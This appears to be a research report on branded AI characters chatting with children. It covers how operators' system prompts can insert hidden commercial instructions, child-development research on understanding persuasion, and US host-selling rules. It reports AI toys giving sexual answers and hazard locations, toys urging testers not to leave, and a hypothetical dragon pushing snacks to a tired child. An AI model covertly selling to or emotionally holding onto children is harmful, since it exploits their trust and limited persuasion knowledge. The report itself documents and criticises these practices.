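# Disclosing persuasive intent when branded AI characters talk with children

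## Brand-run AI characters and who instructs them

A branded agent is a conversational AI character that a company runs, or pays someone else to run, to represent its products or image. Children (here, people under 13) and teenagers (13 to 17) meet these characters in talking toys, apps and the messaging services they also use to write to friends. A branded agent differs from a cereal-box mascot, which shows every child the same face and slogan, because it replies to the particular child, asks questions and may still have the answers on file a week later. The company may also want it to sell. Disclosing persuasive intent means telling young users, in terms they can follow, what the character is trying to get them to think or do and on whose behalf.

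Companies rarely publish the instructions they give their AI characters, so this report uses an invented character, company and app as its example throughout. A snack company runs Pip, a cartoon dragon who chats in an app with children aged 6 to 10 about school, dragons and whatever else they bring up.

### From developer to operator to child

A snack company would normally pay for access to a language model rather than train its own. The developer, such as OpenAI or Google, trains the model, the operator turns it into a character and releases it to the public, and the young user talks to that character. For example, L'Oréal's beauty adviser, Beauty Genius, uses OpenAI's technology, which L'Oréal obtains through Microsoft's cloud service, according to *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026), a report for the US advocacy group Center for Digital Democracy.

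Several companies can be involved in running one branded character. Fenty Beauty, the singer Rihanna's cosmetics company, has an adviser called Rose Amber on WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. A software firm named charles supplies the adviser's product knowledge, tone of voice, quiz logic and guardrails, according to the firm's *Fenty's always-on AI beauty advisor on WhatsApp*. Fenty is still the operator for this report's purposes, whoever wrote the instructions, because the adviser represents its products.

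The operator steers the model mainly through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the user normally does not see. Many models keep nothing from one message to the next, so, as Kopp explains, the application has to assemble the model's input again for every reply. That input consists of the system prompt, the recent conversation, the user's latest message, any saved facts about the user, and any documents the application has looked up. The model's reply depends on this input and on its training.

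This is why adding one sentence to the system prompt can change what a character says to every child. Pip's prompt might contain two pages about dragons, kindness and spelling jokes, to which someone in marketing adds: "If a child is hungry or tired, talk about how good our snacks taste." That is a commercial instruction, meaning an operator's instruction to mention, favour, sell or build liking for a product or brand. Without any retraining, the model receives the new line with every child's request from the next message on. When a girl writes that she is worn out after football, Pip tells her how good the snacks taste. She can't see the instruction behind the reply, and her father, reading the conversation later, sees only a dragon that likes snacks. To learn that the company had arranged it, he would need to see the prompt or many other children's conversations.

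Besides writing the system prompt, an operator can shape a character's conversations through scripts and saved memory. Rose Amber combines scripted sequences, in which the shopper taps buttons, with an AI agent that takes over when the shopper types her own message. If an app stores the fact that a boy's favourite flavour is cheese, weeks later it can add that fact to the text it sends the model, and the character will seem to have remembered.

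Developers set rules for what operators may build, and they can cut an operator off. It is doubtful that this works well for children's products. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* describes a March 2026 investigation by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, which found more than 20 toys running on OpenAI's models. Google's terms forbid using its Gemini models in products for under-18s, yet PIRG found them in BubblePal stuffed animals and Miko robots. The investigators also built simulated teddy-bear chatbots on three major platforms in under 15 minutes, with minimal vetting.

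The one well-known case of enforcement came in November 2025, when PIRG published sexual conversations that its testers had held with Kumma, a teddy bear from the toymaker FoloToy, and OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later. According to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, the bear was back on sale within about a month, apparently with the worst faults fixed. The developer does have power over the operator, but in this case OpenAI used it only after outsiders had tested the toy.

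### Toys, apps and messaging services

AI toys reach the youngest users. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) defines them as physical products with voice chatbots that connect to the internet and respond to children. The organisation, which reviews media for families, tested Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 and rated the overall risk "unacceptable". It also surveyed 1,004 parents of children up to age 8 in December 2025. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that 49% of these parents had bought such a toy or were considering one.

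The operator of an AI toy is the toymaker. NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season* mentions Curio in California, Miko in Mumbai and Keyi in Beijing. Such companies address their explanations to parents. Curio, for example, encourages parents to monitor conversations and choose controls. It is much less clear what, if anything, a toy tells the child about its maker's interests. The toys also have no minimum age like the ones messaging services set, because young children are the market.

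Most of the faults testers have reported in these toys are unrelated to selling. PIRG tested seven for its November 2026 report. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of them, a stuffed panda from GoLabs and a talking bunny from Alilo, gave sexually explicit answers and explained where in a house to find knives and other hazards. Their safety filters grew less reliable as the conversations went on. A rule against pushing products might weaken in the same way, though that is a guess. A toymaker could have its toy promote other toys in the range or a paid upgrade.

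Characters in apps and on websites vary more. In late 2024, Coca-Cola ran an AI Santa Claus that asked people about their holiday memories and made each of them a picture of a Coca-Cola-branded snow globe. More than a million people in 43 markets used it in three weeks. The branding was plainly visible, and the terms of service set a minimum age of 13. Kopp points out that Coca-Cola and its technology partner Microsoft nonetheless described the campaign in family terms, with "kids giggling" over the snow globes. An auditor can evidently learn little about a character's actual users from an age limit in the terms.

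Other apps sell the character itself. The AI company xAI added companion characters to its Grok chatbot in July 2025, and users could reach them even with the app in children's mode. Character.AI, where people create personas and talk to them, introduced advertisements, a virtual currency and new subscription tiers during 2025. In October of that year, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. Many of its personas belong to no brand, so they fit the definition of a branded agent loosely at best. This section includes them because the operator earns more when people keep using the app. A game publisher could operate a character inside its game under the same arrangement.

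In messaging services, the brand's agent appears alongside the user's friends. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, announced AI Sponsored Snaps on 28 April 2026. A message from a brand appears in the Chat tab, and tapping it opens a conversation with an agent supplied by the brand. Snap's *The Future of Ads Is Conversational* promotes the format to advertisers for everything from brand discovery to app installs and purchases. The first partner is Experian, a credit bureau, whose agent answers questions about credit scores and, according to Kopp, steers people towards particular loans and credit cards. The trade site PPC Land notes that the advertiser, not Snapchat, controls what the agent says.

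The Snapchat user sees a sponsorship label, a single light-grey "Ad", which marks the conversation as paid for. The label does not explain what the agent is trying to achieve, which would require an intent disclosure. It also differs from an identity disclosure, which tells people they are talking with an AI.

Snapchat's ordinary minimum age is 13, and Snap's announcement gives no higher one for the new format. A 13-year-old has little use for loans, but Snap expects more brands to use the format. Younger teenagers are clearly on the platform, since *Snapchat implements new restrictions for users under 16* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes limits on who can see the videos and Stories they post. Common Sense Media advises waiting until 16, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics.

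Rose Amber launched the same month; Albrizio (2026) reported it on 1 April. It runs quizzes and recommends Fenty make-up, skin and hair products alongside creators' videos and customers' reviews. According to the beauty-trade publication Glossy, the chat is designed to feel like texting a friend. Glossy's account of the launch mentions no age limit beyond WhatsApp's own, which is usually 13.

The Center for Digital Democracy's *AI and Platform Companies Are Building an Unaccountable Persuasion Pipeline* (2026) objects that a teenager describing her skin problems to Rose Amber sees no obvious advertisement. That is a little strong, since she presumably knows she has opened a chat with a cosmetics company. Her difficulty is in telling whether Rose Amber gives a piece of skin advice because it is good or because Fenty sells the cream.

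The whole conversation with a branded agent belongs to the advertiser. When an ad is placed beside a general assistant's answers, the advertiser buys a space but does not write the assistant's instructions. OpenAI began showing such ads in the free version of ChatGPT in February 2026. They appear below the answer, and the company says that during the test it will not show them to users it predicts are under 18. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, surveyed the major assistants as of May 2026 and found the same general pattern at Microsoft and Google, with labelled ads visually separate from the answer.

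Walmart's shopping assistant, Sparky, falls somewhere between the two. In late 2025 Walmart began testing paid placements in Sparky's replies, so a shopper who asks for a good protein powder may get the name of a brand that paid to be there. Walmart operates Sparky, but that brand also has a commercial interest in the reply.

### What the company may want from the conversation

An operator can have four commercial aims, often several at once:

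- **Direct sale:** the agent tries to get the user to buy, or to ask a parent to buy.
- **Product mention:** the agent brings a product into the talk without asking for anything.
- **Liking for the brand:** the agent tries to leave the user fond of the company or its character.
- **Longer use:** the agent tries to keep the user talking, or to bring them back tomorrow.

Rose Amber's first week shows how these aims mix. In seven days, charles counted more than 5,000 product recommendations, all of which at least mention a product and many of which try to sell one. The firm is prouder that 64% of the people who landed in the chat agreed to keep hearing from Fenty on WhatsApp. Agreeing involves no purchase, but it lets Fenty keep messaging them. Both figures are the vendor's own, from an advertisement for its services. Fenty's head of marketing told Glossy that she loved the format's "one-on-one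 connection", which is closer to the third aim than to the first.

Anyone with Pip's transcripts can find sales pitches and product mentions by searching for the names of the company's snacks. Attempts to make children like Pip or use it longer may not show up in such a search, because they can consist of a remembered birthday, a running joke, or a question at the end of every reply. A character with no commercial purpose might produce exactly the same sentences.

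Qiu and Mei offer a definition that makes the difficulty precise. They treat commercial influence as the difference between two probabilities:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the promoted product, u is the user's preferences, c is the situation, and π is the commercial intervention, such as an added line in a system prompt. The first term is the chance that the agent recommends the product, or that the user picks it, with the intervention in place. The second is the same chance without it. Product mentions are easy to compare by running Pip a few hundred times with the snack line and a few hundred times without it, then counting how often the snack comes up. Liking is harder to compare because it builds up in a child over weeks, and no one can observe how the same child would have felt over that time if Pip had been given different instructions.

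The paper sorts influence into four tiers: product mentions, framing, the redirection of behaviour, and the long-term shaping of preferences. It argues that each tier is harder to detect and contest than the one before. The tiers do not match the four aims exactly, because they classify influence by where it enters rather than by what the company wants. Product mention is the first tier, and liking for the brand belongs in the last. Longer use has no tier of its own, but it gives the other kinds of influence more time to work.

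Children's liking for a character is commercially valuable partly because they give it so readily. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues (2021) asked children of 6 to 10, Pip's age group, about a digital assistant they knew, and 65% agreed that it could be a friend, though 83% also thought it fine for someone to sell it. The Digital Wellness Lab's *Children & Artificial Intelligence*, a literature review that reports the study, also covers experiments in which attachment benefited children. Calvert and colleagues (2020) had children of 4 to 6 play a maths game with the television character Dora the Explorer while a researcher secretly supplied Dora's replies. Children who felt closer to Dora did better at the task. Neither study involved a brand's chatbot or anything for sale, and Pip's warmth is not evidence of a commercial instruction, since a good teacher would also make Pip warm. But a snack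 company could use the same affection that gets a child to answer a sum. This worry is long-standing in television, where the practice of a programme's own character selling to the children who watch it is called host-selling.

Attempts to prolong a session are sometimes crude enough to notice. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025; quoted in FlowingData, 2025) reports that in PIRG's first round of AI toy tests, two toys at times discouraged testers from leaving after they said they needed to go. The testers were adults looking for problems. A 7-year-old whom Pip asks to stay for one more riddle has less reason to wonder about the request, and the riddle does not have to mention a snack. Whether the riddle is there for fun or to lengthen the session depends on the company's instructions, and the transcript alone may not show which it is.

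## What children understand about selling at each age

A 7-year-old will suspect that Pip's extra riddle serves the snack company only if she already knows something about companies and what they want. Researchers usually divide that knowledge into steps, and children mostly take them in this order:

1. They tell an advertisement from the content around it.
2. They grasp selling intent: someone wants them to buy the thing.
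3. They grasp persuasive intent: someone wants to change what they think or feel about the thing, so that they will want it.
4. They use this knowledge while the advertisement is in front of them, without a reminder.

The girl who was worn out after football read how good the snacks taste. To see through that reply, she has to notice that it isn't ordinary dragon talk and work out that a company wants her to buy snacks and hopes she will come to connect them with feeling better. She has to do this while chatting with a dragon she likes. If the company only wants her to be fond of Pip, knowing about selling won't help her much, because nothing in the chat is for sale. She would need to understand persuasive intent, which children grasp later than selling.

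### How the knowledge develops

Much of this research goes back to Friestad and Wright's *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), which describes how people form beliefs about persuaders' goals and tactics and use those beliefs to cope with attempts to persuade them. In the model, a consumer comes to an advertisement with knowledge about the product, whoever is behind the message, and persuasion itself.

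Persuasion knowledge can change how a person interprets something they have just heard. A customer trying on a coat enjoys the shop assistant's compliment until she recognises it as a sales tactic, and then she may think less of the assistant. She may still buy the coat, since coping with persuasion doesn't have to mean refusing. An intent disclosure is meant to help a child reinterpret what Pip says in the same way.

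Friestad and Wright's persuasion knowledge model has grown more important over three decades, according to Isaac and Calder (2025) in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*. But Friestad and Wright were writing about adult consumers, so anyone who applies their model to children also needs to explain when children develop persuasion knowledge.

One explanation for why children understand selling intent before persuasive intent rests on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people want, know and believe. Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg (2009), in *Do children's cognitive advertising defenses reduce their desire for advertised products?*, take it from the psychologists Moses and Baldwin. To understand selling intent, a child has to see that the advertiser wants her to do something, while persuasive intent requires her to see that the advertiser wants her to want or believe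 something. The second is harder because she has to think about one person's plans for another person's mind. The ages in their Dutch survey fit this explanation. Understanding of selling intent grew from about age 8, while understanding of persuasive intent rose clearly only at about 10.

When Pip the dragon talks to a child, the intent to persuade is the company's, so the child has to attribute it to people who never appear in the chat. Television commercials mostly lack this complication.

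Lapierre's *Development and persuasion understanding* (2015) tested the theory-of-mind account on 79 American children aged 6 to 9, who watched television commercials for toys and a cereal. Children with a better-developed theory of mind understood selling intent better, after controlling for age and language skills. Age itself did not predict understanding of either selling intent or persuasive intent. Two 8-year-olds may therefore differ a good deal in what they understand, though the sample was too small and the age range too narrow to show that age is irrelevant.

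Many later writers use the stages from Deborah Roedder John's 1999 review, *Consumer Socialization of Children*. In her perceptual stage, from about age 3 to 7, children go by what they can see and hear, and may recognise a commercial by how short it is. In the analytical stage, from about 7 to 11, they start to reason about motives and to take another person's point of view. In the reflective stage, from about 11 to 16, they think harder about how markets and social life work and grow more sceptical.

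John also distinguished between having knowledge and being able to retrieve it. Children under about 7 have trouble storing and retrieving what they learn, even with help. Those of about 7 to 11, whom John calls "cued processors", often have the knowledge but don't retrieve it unless something prompts them. From about 12, children are increasingly able to retrieve it unprompted. So a 9-year-old may tell her teacher what advertisements are for and an hour later believe what a branded character says about snacks. This is the best argument for putting a disclosure inside the chat, where it could act as the prompt, and not only on a settings page for parents.

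The stages draw heavily on the work of the psychologist Jean Piaget. *Young children's knowledge of television advertising* points out that research in his tradition assumes a one-to-one match between a child's age and a stage of development. Lapierre's result is a reason to doubt that match. A designer can use the stages to choose a cautious starting point for an age group, but can't tell from them what a particular child understands.

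### The McDonald's experiment

The clearest evidence on the gap between selling and persuasive intent comes from Carter, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Children's understanding of the selling versus persuasive intent of junk food advertising*. They questioned the common assumption that children could defend themselves once they could describe selling, at around 8. They suspected that earlier studies had conflated the two kinds of intent, and that children might not understand persuasive intent, the better defence, until much later.

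Researchers recruited 594 children from ten primary schools in Perth, Western Australia, covering every school year from pre-primary (ages 4 to 5) to Grade 7 (ages 11 to 12). They showed the children a McDonald's television advertisement, then tested what the children thought television advertising was for, both by having them point to pictures and by talking with them in groups of three or four.

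Understanding rose with age on every measure. By ages 7 to 8, a majority of the children could identify selling intent, whether they answered by pointing or by talking, and by 11 to 12, 90% could. Awareness of persuasive intent emerged slowly, with only 40% of the oldest group showing it.

The 40% figure is a rough estimate. Group discussion could have raised or lowered it, because a child may repeat a neighbour's answer or keep quiet about their own. All the children also lived in one city and saw the same advertisement. The test was not especially hard, since the advertisement was for a very famous brand and in a format that children find comparatively easy to recognise. An operator who defends Pip by saying that 11-year-olds know what advertising is would be right that they understand it as selling, but these figures suggest that most of them do not understand that it is meant to persuade.

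Knowing that advertisers persuade is also different from knowing how they do it. *Children's understanding of advertisers' persuasive tactics* (2011) compared children of 8 to 12 with adults and found that understanding of these tactics improved steadily with age, with a marked rise at around 10. Children generally understood celebrity endorsement earlier than product demonstration. This is mildly encouraging because Pip resembles a celebrity endorser, but the finding may not fully apply to a character that remembers personal details such as a child's birthday.

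### Why studies report different ages

Other researchers give different ages, and much of the difference comes from how they question children. When Oates and colleagues interviewed children about television advertising, none of the 6-year-olds mentioned persuasion, and only a quarter of the 8-year-olds and a third of the 10-year-olds did, according to the Advertising Association's *Children and commercial communications* (2014). The association represents the British advertising industry, which has no obvious reason to understate children's understanding.

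To answer an open question such as "Why do they show advertisements?", a young child has to recall the idea and put it into words. A child with a vague but correct idea may shrug, and the researcher will count them as not understanding. Interviews therefore tend to give later ages for when children understand advertising.

When a test uses pictures or multiple-choice questions, children don't have to put their answers into words, so more of them pass, and at younger ages. Some pass by luck, since about a quarter of the children who don't know the answer will still point to the right picture out of four.

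Rozendaal and colleagues tried to avoid both problems. After each of three commercials, they asked children aged 8 to 12 whether the commercial wanted them to buy the product (selling intent) and whether it wanted them to like it (persuasive intent). A child guessing at random would get all three answers to a question right only one time in eight. But the right answer was always yes, so a child who agreed with everything would get full marks. The average score was 2.47 out of 3 for selling intent and 1.88 for persuasive intent. The second score is about 63% correct, well above the 40% that Carter and colleagues found among their oldest children.

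No single method gives the true age at which children understand selling. The interview figures are the safer guide to what a child will work out alone in a chat with Pip, because nobody there shows her a row of possible motives and asks her to choose. The picture tests are a better guide to what she could understand with an explanation.

The medium matters too. Most of the ages above come from television, where a commercial usually has a beginning and an end. *Children's recognition of advertisements* suggests that young children are far worse at recognising advertisements on a web page. Several experiments bear out the general point for blurred advertising, meaning advertising that is hard to tell apart from the entertainment or information around it. Packer, Croker and colleagues (2022), in *Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities*, collected them in a review:

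- Owen and colleagues showed 134 British children of 6 to 10 various kinds of promotion. The children understood television advertising better than film placements, sponsorship, cartoon characters on cereal boxes and advergames, which are games built to promote a brand.
- Waiguny and colleagues compared a Nesquik advergame with a Nesquik commercial among Austrian children of 8 to 10. The children were more likely to spot the commercial purpose of the commercial. In a second experiment, becoming absorbed in the game could override what a child knew about persuasion.
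- Hudders and Cauberghe used a promotion for the Wii games console inside a cartoon film clip. Only 1% of Belgian children aged 7 to 9 understood its persuasive intent, and 12% of those aged 10 to 12.

*Children and Adolescents' Advertising Literacy in the Face of New Digital Formats* (Feijoo, Núñez-Gómez and Álvarez-Flores, 2025), a later overview, cites research in which nearly 75% of children aged 8 to 9 who had received no lessons about advertising failed to identify advergames as promotion. Talking with Pip is more like playing a game than watching a commercial break, so children probably recognize selling by a branded agent at a later age than they do in television advertising, though none of these studies tested such an agent.

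### Whether understanding protects a child

Packer and colleagues come close to concluding that understanding advertising doesn't help children, in which case all this would matter less to a designer. They looked for experiments published since 2010, with participants aged 6 to 17, that measured understanding of advertising or attitudes to the product or brand. They found 38 articles, though a few samples fell slightly outside that age range.

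Nine of the studies, all on attitudes, were similar enough to pool. Young people who had seen advertising for a product or brand liked it more than those who had seen no advertising or an advertisement for something else. The difference was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.64), which means the average young person who saw the advertising liked the product more than about 65% of those who did not. The effect was nearly the same for digital advertising (0.35) as for other kinds (0.36), even though children understood digital advertising less well.

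Seven studies examined whether participants who understood advertising better were less affected by it. In five, understanding made no detectable difference. For example, when Dutch teenagers aged 13 to 18 played a pizza-making game with a brand's logo in it, recognising the game's commercial purpose had no effect on how they felt about the brand. Packer and colleagues concluded that greater understanding does not protect young people.

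The review's conclusion is worded a little too strongly. Five results against two is a count of studies, not a pooled estimate, and none of the five had more than a few hundred participants, so each could easily have missed a modest protective effect. Still, the review does undermine an assumption operators would like to make, that a child who understands advertising is safe from it.

The reviewers also could not pool the results on understanding, because the studies measured it in such different ways, or those on the influence of age, because they lacked suitable data. In separate analyses, advertising improved attitudes both in participants up to 12 and in those over 12, but this doesn't show whether or when the effect shrinks as children grow up. Among the individual studies that compared ages, eight found that understanding rose with age and four found no difference. In one Dutch study,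 12- to 14-year-olds were better than 15- to 16-year-olds at recognising a sponsored YouTube video. Few of the studies included teenagers.

The results that Packer and colleagues pooled varied widely between studies, and most of the advertising was for unhealthy food or e-cigarettes. Their searches ended in December 2020, before children had branded chatbots to talk to. They recommend reducing children's exposure to advertising rather than relying on disclosures or lessons. This may be right, but it needs other evidence, because their review excluded experiments on disclosures and lessons. In their introduction to a journal's special issue, Feijoo and colleagues agree that it is not enough to know what advertising is, but they do not pool any results.

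Some studies do find that understanding helps. Rozendaal and colleagues asked their 296 Dutch children how often they watched six television programmes that carried a lot of advertising, and how often they wanted things they saw in commercials. Children who saw more advertising wanted advertised products more often. Recognising a commercial or understanding its selling intent made no difference to this link, but among children aged 10 to 12, the link was weaker for those who understood persuasive intent.

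Among children under 10 the pattern was reversed, and those who understood persuasive intent showed a stronger link. Rozendaal and colleagues suggest that following a commercial takes up all of a younger child's attention, leaving none for arguing against it. Knowing about advertising may then only help the child absorb the message. But the result might be a fluke, since it was the only one of ten interaction terms in the analysis to reach statistical significance, and a one-time survey cannot show cause.

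Two experiments in the review by Packer and colleagues are consistent with the result for older children. Verhellen and colleagues showed Belgian children aged 11 to 14 various promotions for ice lollies, and those without persuasion knowledge came to like the brand more than those with it. Tarabashkina and colleagues showed Australian children aged 7 to 13 a pop-up ad for a cookie. Children who understood the ad's persuasive intent liked the cookie less, but only if they also knew it was unhealthy.

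The newest evidence concerns older teenagers. For *Effects of social media sponsorship disclosure on adolescents' advertising literacy* (2026), Lin, Chang and colleagues showed 3,149 Taiwanese students aged 15 to 18 a social media post about a birthday party with alcohol-free Heineken. Of those who saw it without a label, 65% recognised it as an advertisement. Across the whole sample, students who recognised the advertisement were more critical of it, and the more critical students were less inclined to buy the drink. These too are correlations, and students who disliked the post to begin with may have examined it more closely.

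Lin and colleagues distinguish conceptual advertising literacy (knowing what an advertisement is and what it is for) from attitudinal advertising literacy (being critical of it). The distinction may explain some of the conflict between studies, because a child can know that Pip works for a snack company and not mind.

The food marketing defence model holds that a child can resist food marketing only if she is aware of the advertising, understands its persuasive intent, is able to resist, and wants to. *It's Just Addictive People That Make Addictive Videos* (Coates, Hardman and colleagues, 2020) applies this model to YouTube. Many of the studies above measured awareness or understanding and then looked for resistance. If the model is right, they would often find none, because a child could be aware of the advertising and understand its intent but still be unable or unwilling to resist it.

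Children's ability to resist advertising depends partly on self-control. Hoek (2020) reports a small experiment with children aged 10 to 13 in which inhibitory control, the capacity to hold back an automatic response, played an important part in countering the effects of advertising. Younger children generally have less inhibitory control.

A friendly character may do the most damage by weakening children's wish to resist. Coates and colleagues showed 24 children aged 10 and 11 in Liverpool a YouTuber's paid video for Nutella and discussed it with them in groups of four. The children understood that the video was meant to persuade them, but this doesn't contradict the 40% in Perth, because the interviewer had told them beforehand that they were about to see marketing. Most were sceptical of such marketing in general but noticeably more sympathetic when they knew the YouTuber, who didn't feel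 like a stranger. They believed that the marketing affected them but that they could resist it.

Only two dozen children answered, and they were describing themselves, but their answers suggest what might happen with Pip, a dragon designed not to feel like a stranger. Telling a child that Pip's company wants her to like its snacks can help her notice and understand the advertising, but it cannot give her more self-control, and she may not want to resist a character she thinks of as a friend.

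### What a designer may assume

The table gives cautious working assumptions for each age band. Entries marked TV are based on television research, and children will probably understand less in a chat. None of the entries comes from a conversation with an AI character.

| Age | What a designer may assume | What a designer may not assume |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | Some children can tell a commercial from a programme (TV). | That they know what an advertisement is for (TV). |
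| 6 to 7 | Many can tell a commercial from a programme, and some know that it is meant to sell (TV). | Any grasp of persuasive intent (TV). That they will recognise advertising on a web page as well as on television (web pages). |
| 8 to 9 | Most know that commercials try to sell things (TV). | That they grasp persuasive intent, which only a quarter of 8-year-olds mentioned in interviews (TV). That they will spot advertising inside a game, which most missed in one study (games). That they will use what they know without a prompt (mainly TV). |
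| 10 to 12 | Nearly all know by 11 or 12 that commercials try to sell things (TV). Some can also explain persuasion, especially if someone has told them to expect it (TV, online video). | That most grasp persuasive intent, which 40% did at 11 to 12 (TV). That those who grasp it will be less affected (TV, games, film clips, web pages). |
| 13 to 17 | From 15, a majority recognise an unlabelled paid post (social media). | That nearly all will recognise one (social media). That understanding improves steadily through the teens (online video). That recognising an advertisement stops it from working (games). |

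## When a character's talk counts as advertising

A child who can't tell which parts of a chat are advertising depends on adults to separate them from the rest, so those adults need a way to decide which lines count. American television regulators worked on a similar problem half a century ago, when cartoon characters advertised cereal during the breaks in their own programmes.

### The rule against host-selling

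In February 1970, Action for Children's Television, a Boston campaign group, petitioned the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, for better children's television. The group's leader, Peggy Charren, later told the commissioners that the petition had led to their 1974 policy statement (Education Week, 1982). Much of that statement concerned programmes, but Community Video Report (1974) lists avoiding host-selling among the new requirements for stations.

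The FCC's 1974 policy relied on two findings about children, which its later notice *Children's Television Obligations Of Digital Television Broadcasters* (2000) quotes. Children are more "trusting and vulnerable to commercial 'pitches' than adults", and they "cannot distinguish conceptually between programming and advertising". Both findings apply to host-selling, which the notice limits to commercials during or next to the character's own show. A boy who has followed Fred Flintstone through a story is inclined to believe him about cereal too. Because the commercial uses the same face and voice, the boy also loses one of the best signs that the story has stopped.

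The FCC also wanted stations to separate programmes from commercials. The later form of this rule required a "bumper" of at least five seconds with a message such as "and now a word from our sponsor". A bumper can show a child that the story has stopped, but it doesn't change her trust in Fred. Keeping him out of the commercial stops the advertiser from using that trust.

The policy was weak at first, since the FCC had only said that it expected broadcasters to comply. Action for Children's Television thought the policy inadequate and challenged it in court, but the D.C. Circuit upheld it in *Action for Children's Television v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). The broadcasters' trade body had its own ban on host-selling, but an antitrust ruling forced it to abandon its advertising guidelines. Kunkel reports in *Children's understanding of television advertising* (1984) that a growing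 number of stations then let characters advertise products next to their own shows, though the three national networks kept policies against it. Congress endorsed the FCC's policies on host-selling and separation in the Children's Television Act of 1990.

Even after that, Shanahan and Hyman found 37 violations since 1998 listed on the FCC's enforcement page. Their figure also covers programme-length commercials, in which a station airs a show based on a product together with advertisements for that product.

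The FCC's 2004 order, *Children’s Television Obligations Of Digital Television Broadcasters*, extended the idea to the web. A station could show a web address during a children's programme only if the site passed four tests, and it could not send children to a site where the programme's characters sold things. The FCC's *Broadcast Services; Children’s Television; Cable Operators* (2006) kept the four tests largely unchanged but narrowed the host-selling restriction and exempted certain third-party sites. The web rules still worked through the television station, which had to be careful about which addresses it showed on screen.

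The host-selling rule applies to television companies and covers programmes made for children of 12 and under. In the transcript of *Protecting Kids from Stealth Advertising in Digital Media* (2022), a workshop held by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, Mamie Kresses explains that the FCC's limits cover broadcast, cable and satellite television but not online content or video games. Kresses heads the Children's Advertising Review Unit, a self-regulatory body set up by the advertising industry. The rule's terms therefore don't cover a chatbot, although other laws may. A television station would break the rule if it ran Pip's snack commercial during a Pip cartoon, but the snack company can have Pip say the same words in its app without breaking it.

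The rule would fit a chatbot badly in any case. It allowed Fred to sell cereal during another character's programme, so an advertiser could comply by moving the commercial. Everything Pip says is part of Pip's own show, and the chat has no commercial breaks to separate with bumpers unless the company creates them.

### What host-selling did in experiments

The FCC made its policy before there was much experimental evidence. When Kunkel reviewed the literature in 1984, he found only one experiment on host-selling, which Charles Atkin had reported in 1975.

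Atkin showed children aged 3 to 7 a commercial in which the Flintstones ate their branded cereal, Fruity Pebbles. Some children saw it during a Flintstones cartoon. Others saw it during a different programme after watching the cartoon, and a control group saw it during the different programme without watching the cartoon. He then asked whether they remembered the Flintstones eating cereal and, if so, whether it happened in the programme or in a commercial.

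Of the children who had seen the commercial during the cartoon and remembered the scene, 25% mistakenly placed it in the programme. Host-selling does not seem to have caused this confusion, because the other groups did no better and the children who had seen the cartoon and the commercial separately were slightly more confused. But host-selling did seem to make the cereal more appealing, since the children who saw the commercial during the cartoon wanted it significantly more than the control group did.

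Kunkel's own experiment was more careful. He randomly assigned 152 children in Los Angeles, 72 aged 4 to 5 and 80 aged 7 to 8, to videotapes. Each tape held an 11-minute cartoon, a bumper and a 30-second cereal commercial. In the host-selling version, a Flintstones cartoon came before a Flintstones commercial, or a Smurfs cartoon before a Smurfs commercial. In the ordinary version, Kunkel swapped the two commercials, so both versions used the same cartoons and commercials in different combinations.

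Each child then received five photographs, four from the cartoon and one from the commercial, and used them to retell the story. A child who included the commercial in the story had failed to distinguish it from the cartoon. Afterwards the interviewer showed the child the picture of the commercial and asked whether it was part of the show, a commercial or something else. The children also rated the cereal and said whether they would ask their mothers to buy it.

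| Measure | Ages 4–5, ordinary | Ages 4–5, host-selling | Ages 7–8, ordinary | Ages 7–8, host-selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the commercial out of the story | 31% | 24% | 64% | 42% |
| Called it a commercial when asked | 91% | 76% | 97% | 85% |
| Liking for the cereal (1 to 5) | 4.94 | 4.57 | 4.23 | 4.61 |
| Would ask mother to buy it (1 to 4) | 3.82 | 3.68 | 3.18 | 3.66 |

Host-selling made children worse at telling the commercial from the programme on both measures. Kunkel had expected this only of the younger group, but the 7- and 8-year-olds were affected at least as much. They were also the ones who responded more warmly to the cereal when the characters advertising it had just entertained them. Kunkel (1988) published the same two conclusions in *Children and Host-Selling Television Commercials*. Host-selling did not affect which picture the children chose (buying the cereal,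 eating it or watching television) to show what the commercial was meant to get them to do.

Atkin found more desire but no more confusion, while Kunkel found more confusion in both age groups and more desire only in the older one. Kunkel convincingly explains why their findings on confusion differ. Atkin questioned only children who remembered the cereal scene, and fewer children remembered it in the groups that had watched the Flintstones cartoon, so he may have excluded some of the most confused children. He also analysed children aged 3 to 7 as one group.

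Kunkel's scales may partly explain the disagreement over desire. His younger children gave the cereal 4.94 out of 5 after the ordinary version, which left host-selling almost no room to raise the score. The evidence for the liking result is also weaker than he reported. His dissertation's table lists a significance level of 0.01 for the difference between the age groups' reactions, but the F value beside it, 3.71, corresponds to about 0.06. The result for asking mothers remains significant, at about 0.01.

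There is decent evidence that a familiar character makes selling harder to notice, and thinner evidence that it makes children want the product more. Both experiments used television commercials, which have louder sound, faster cuts and odder voices than the programmes around them. Kunkel thought such features might help even young children spot a commercial. A child gets no such cues when Pip mentions a snack during a conversation about football.

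Every tape in Kunkel's study had a bumper, yet few children mentioned it when they explained how they knew something was a commercial. Kunkel pointed out that the bumpers, like those on real network television, showed the programme's own characters, and he suggested trying one that didn't. If Pip announces an advertisement in its usual voice, the announcement may work no better than a bumper with Fred Flintstone on it.

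### Blurred advertising

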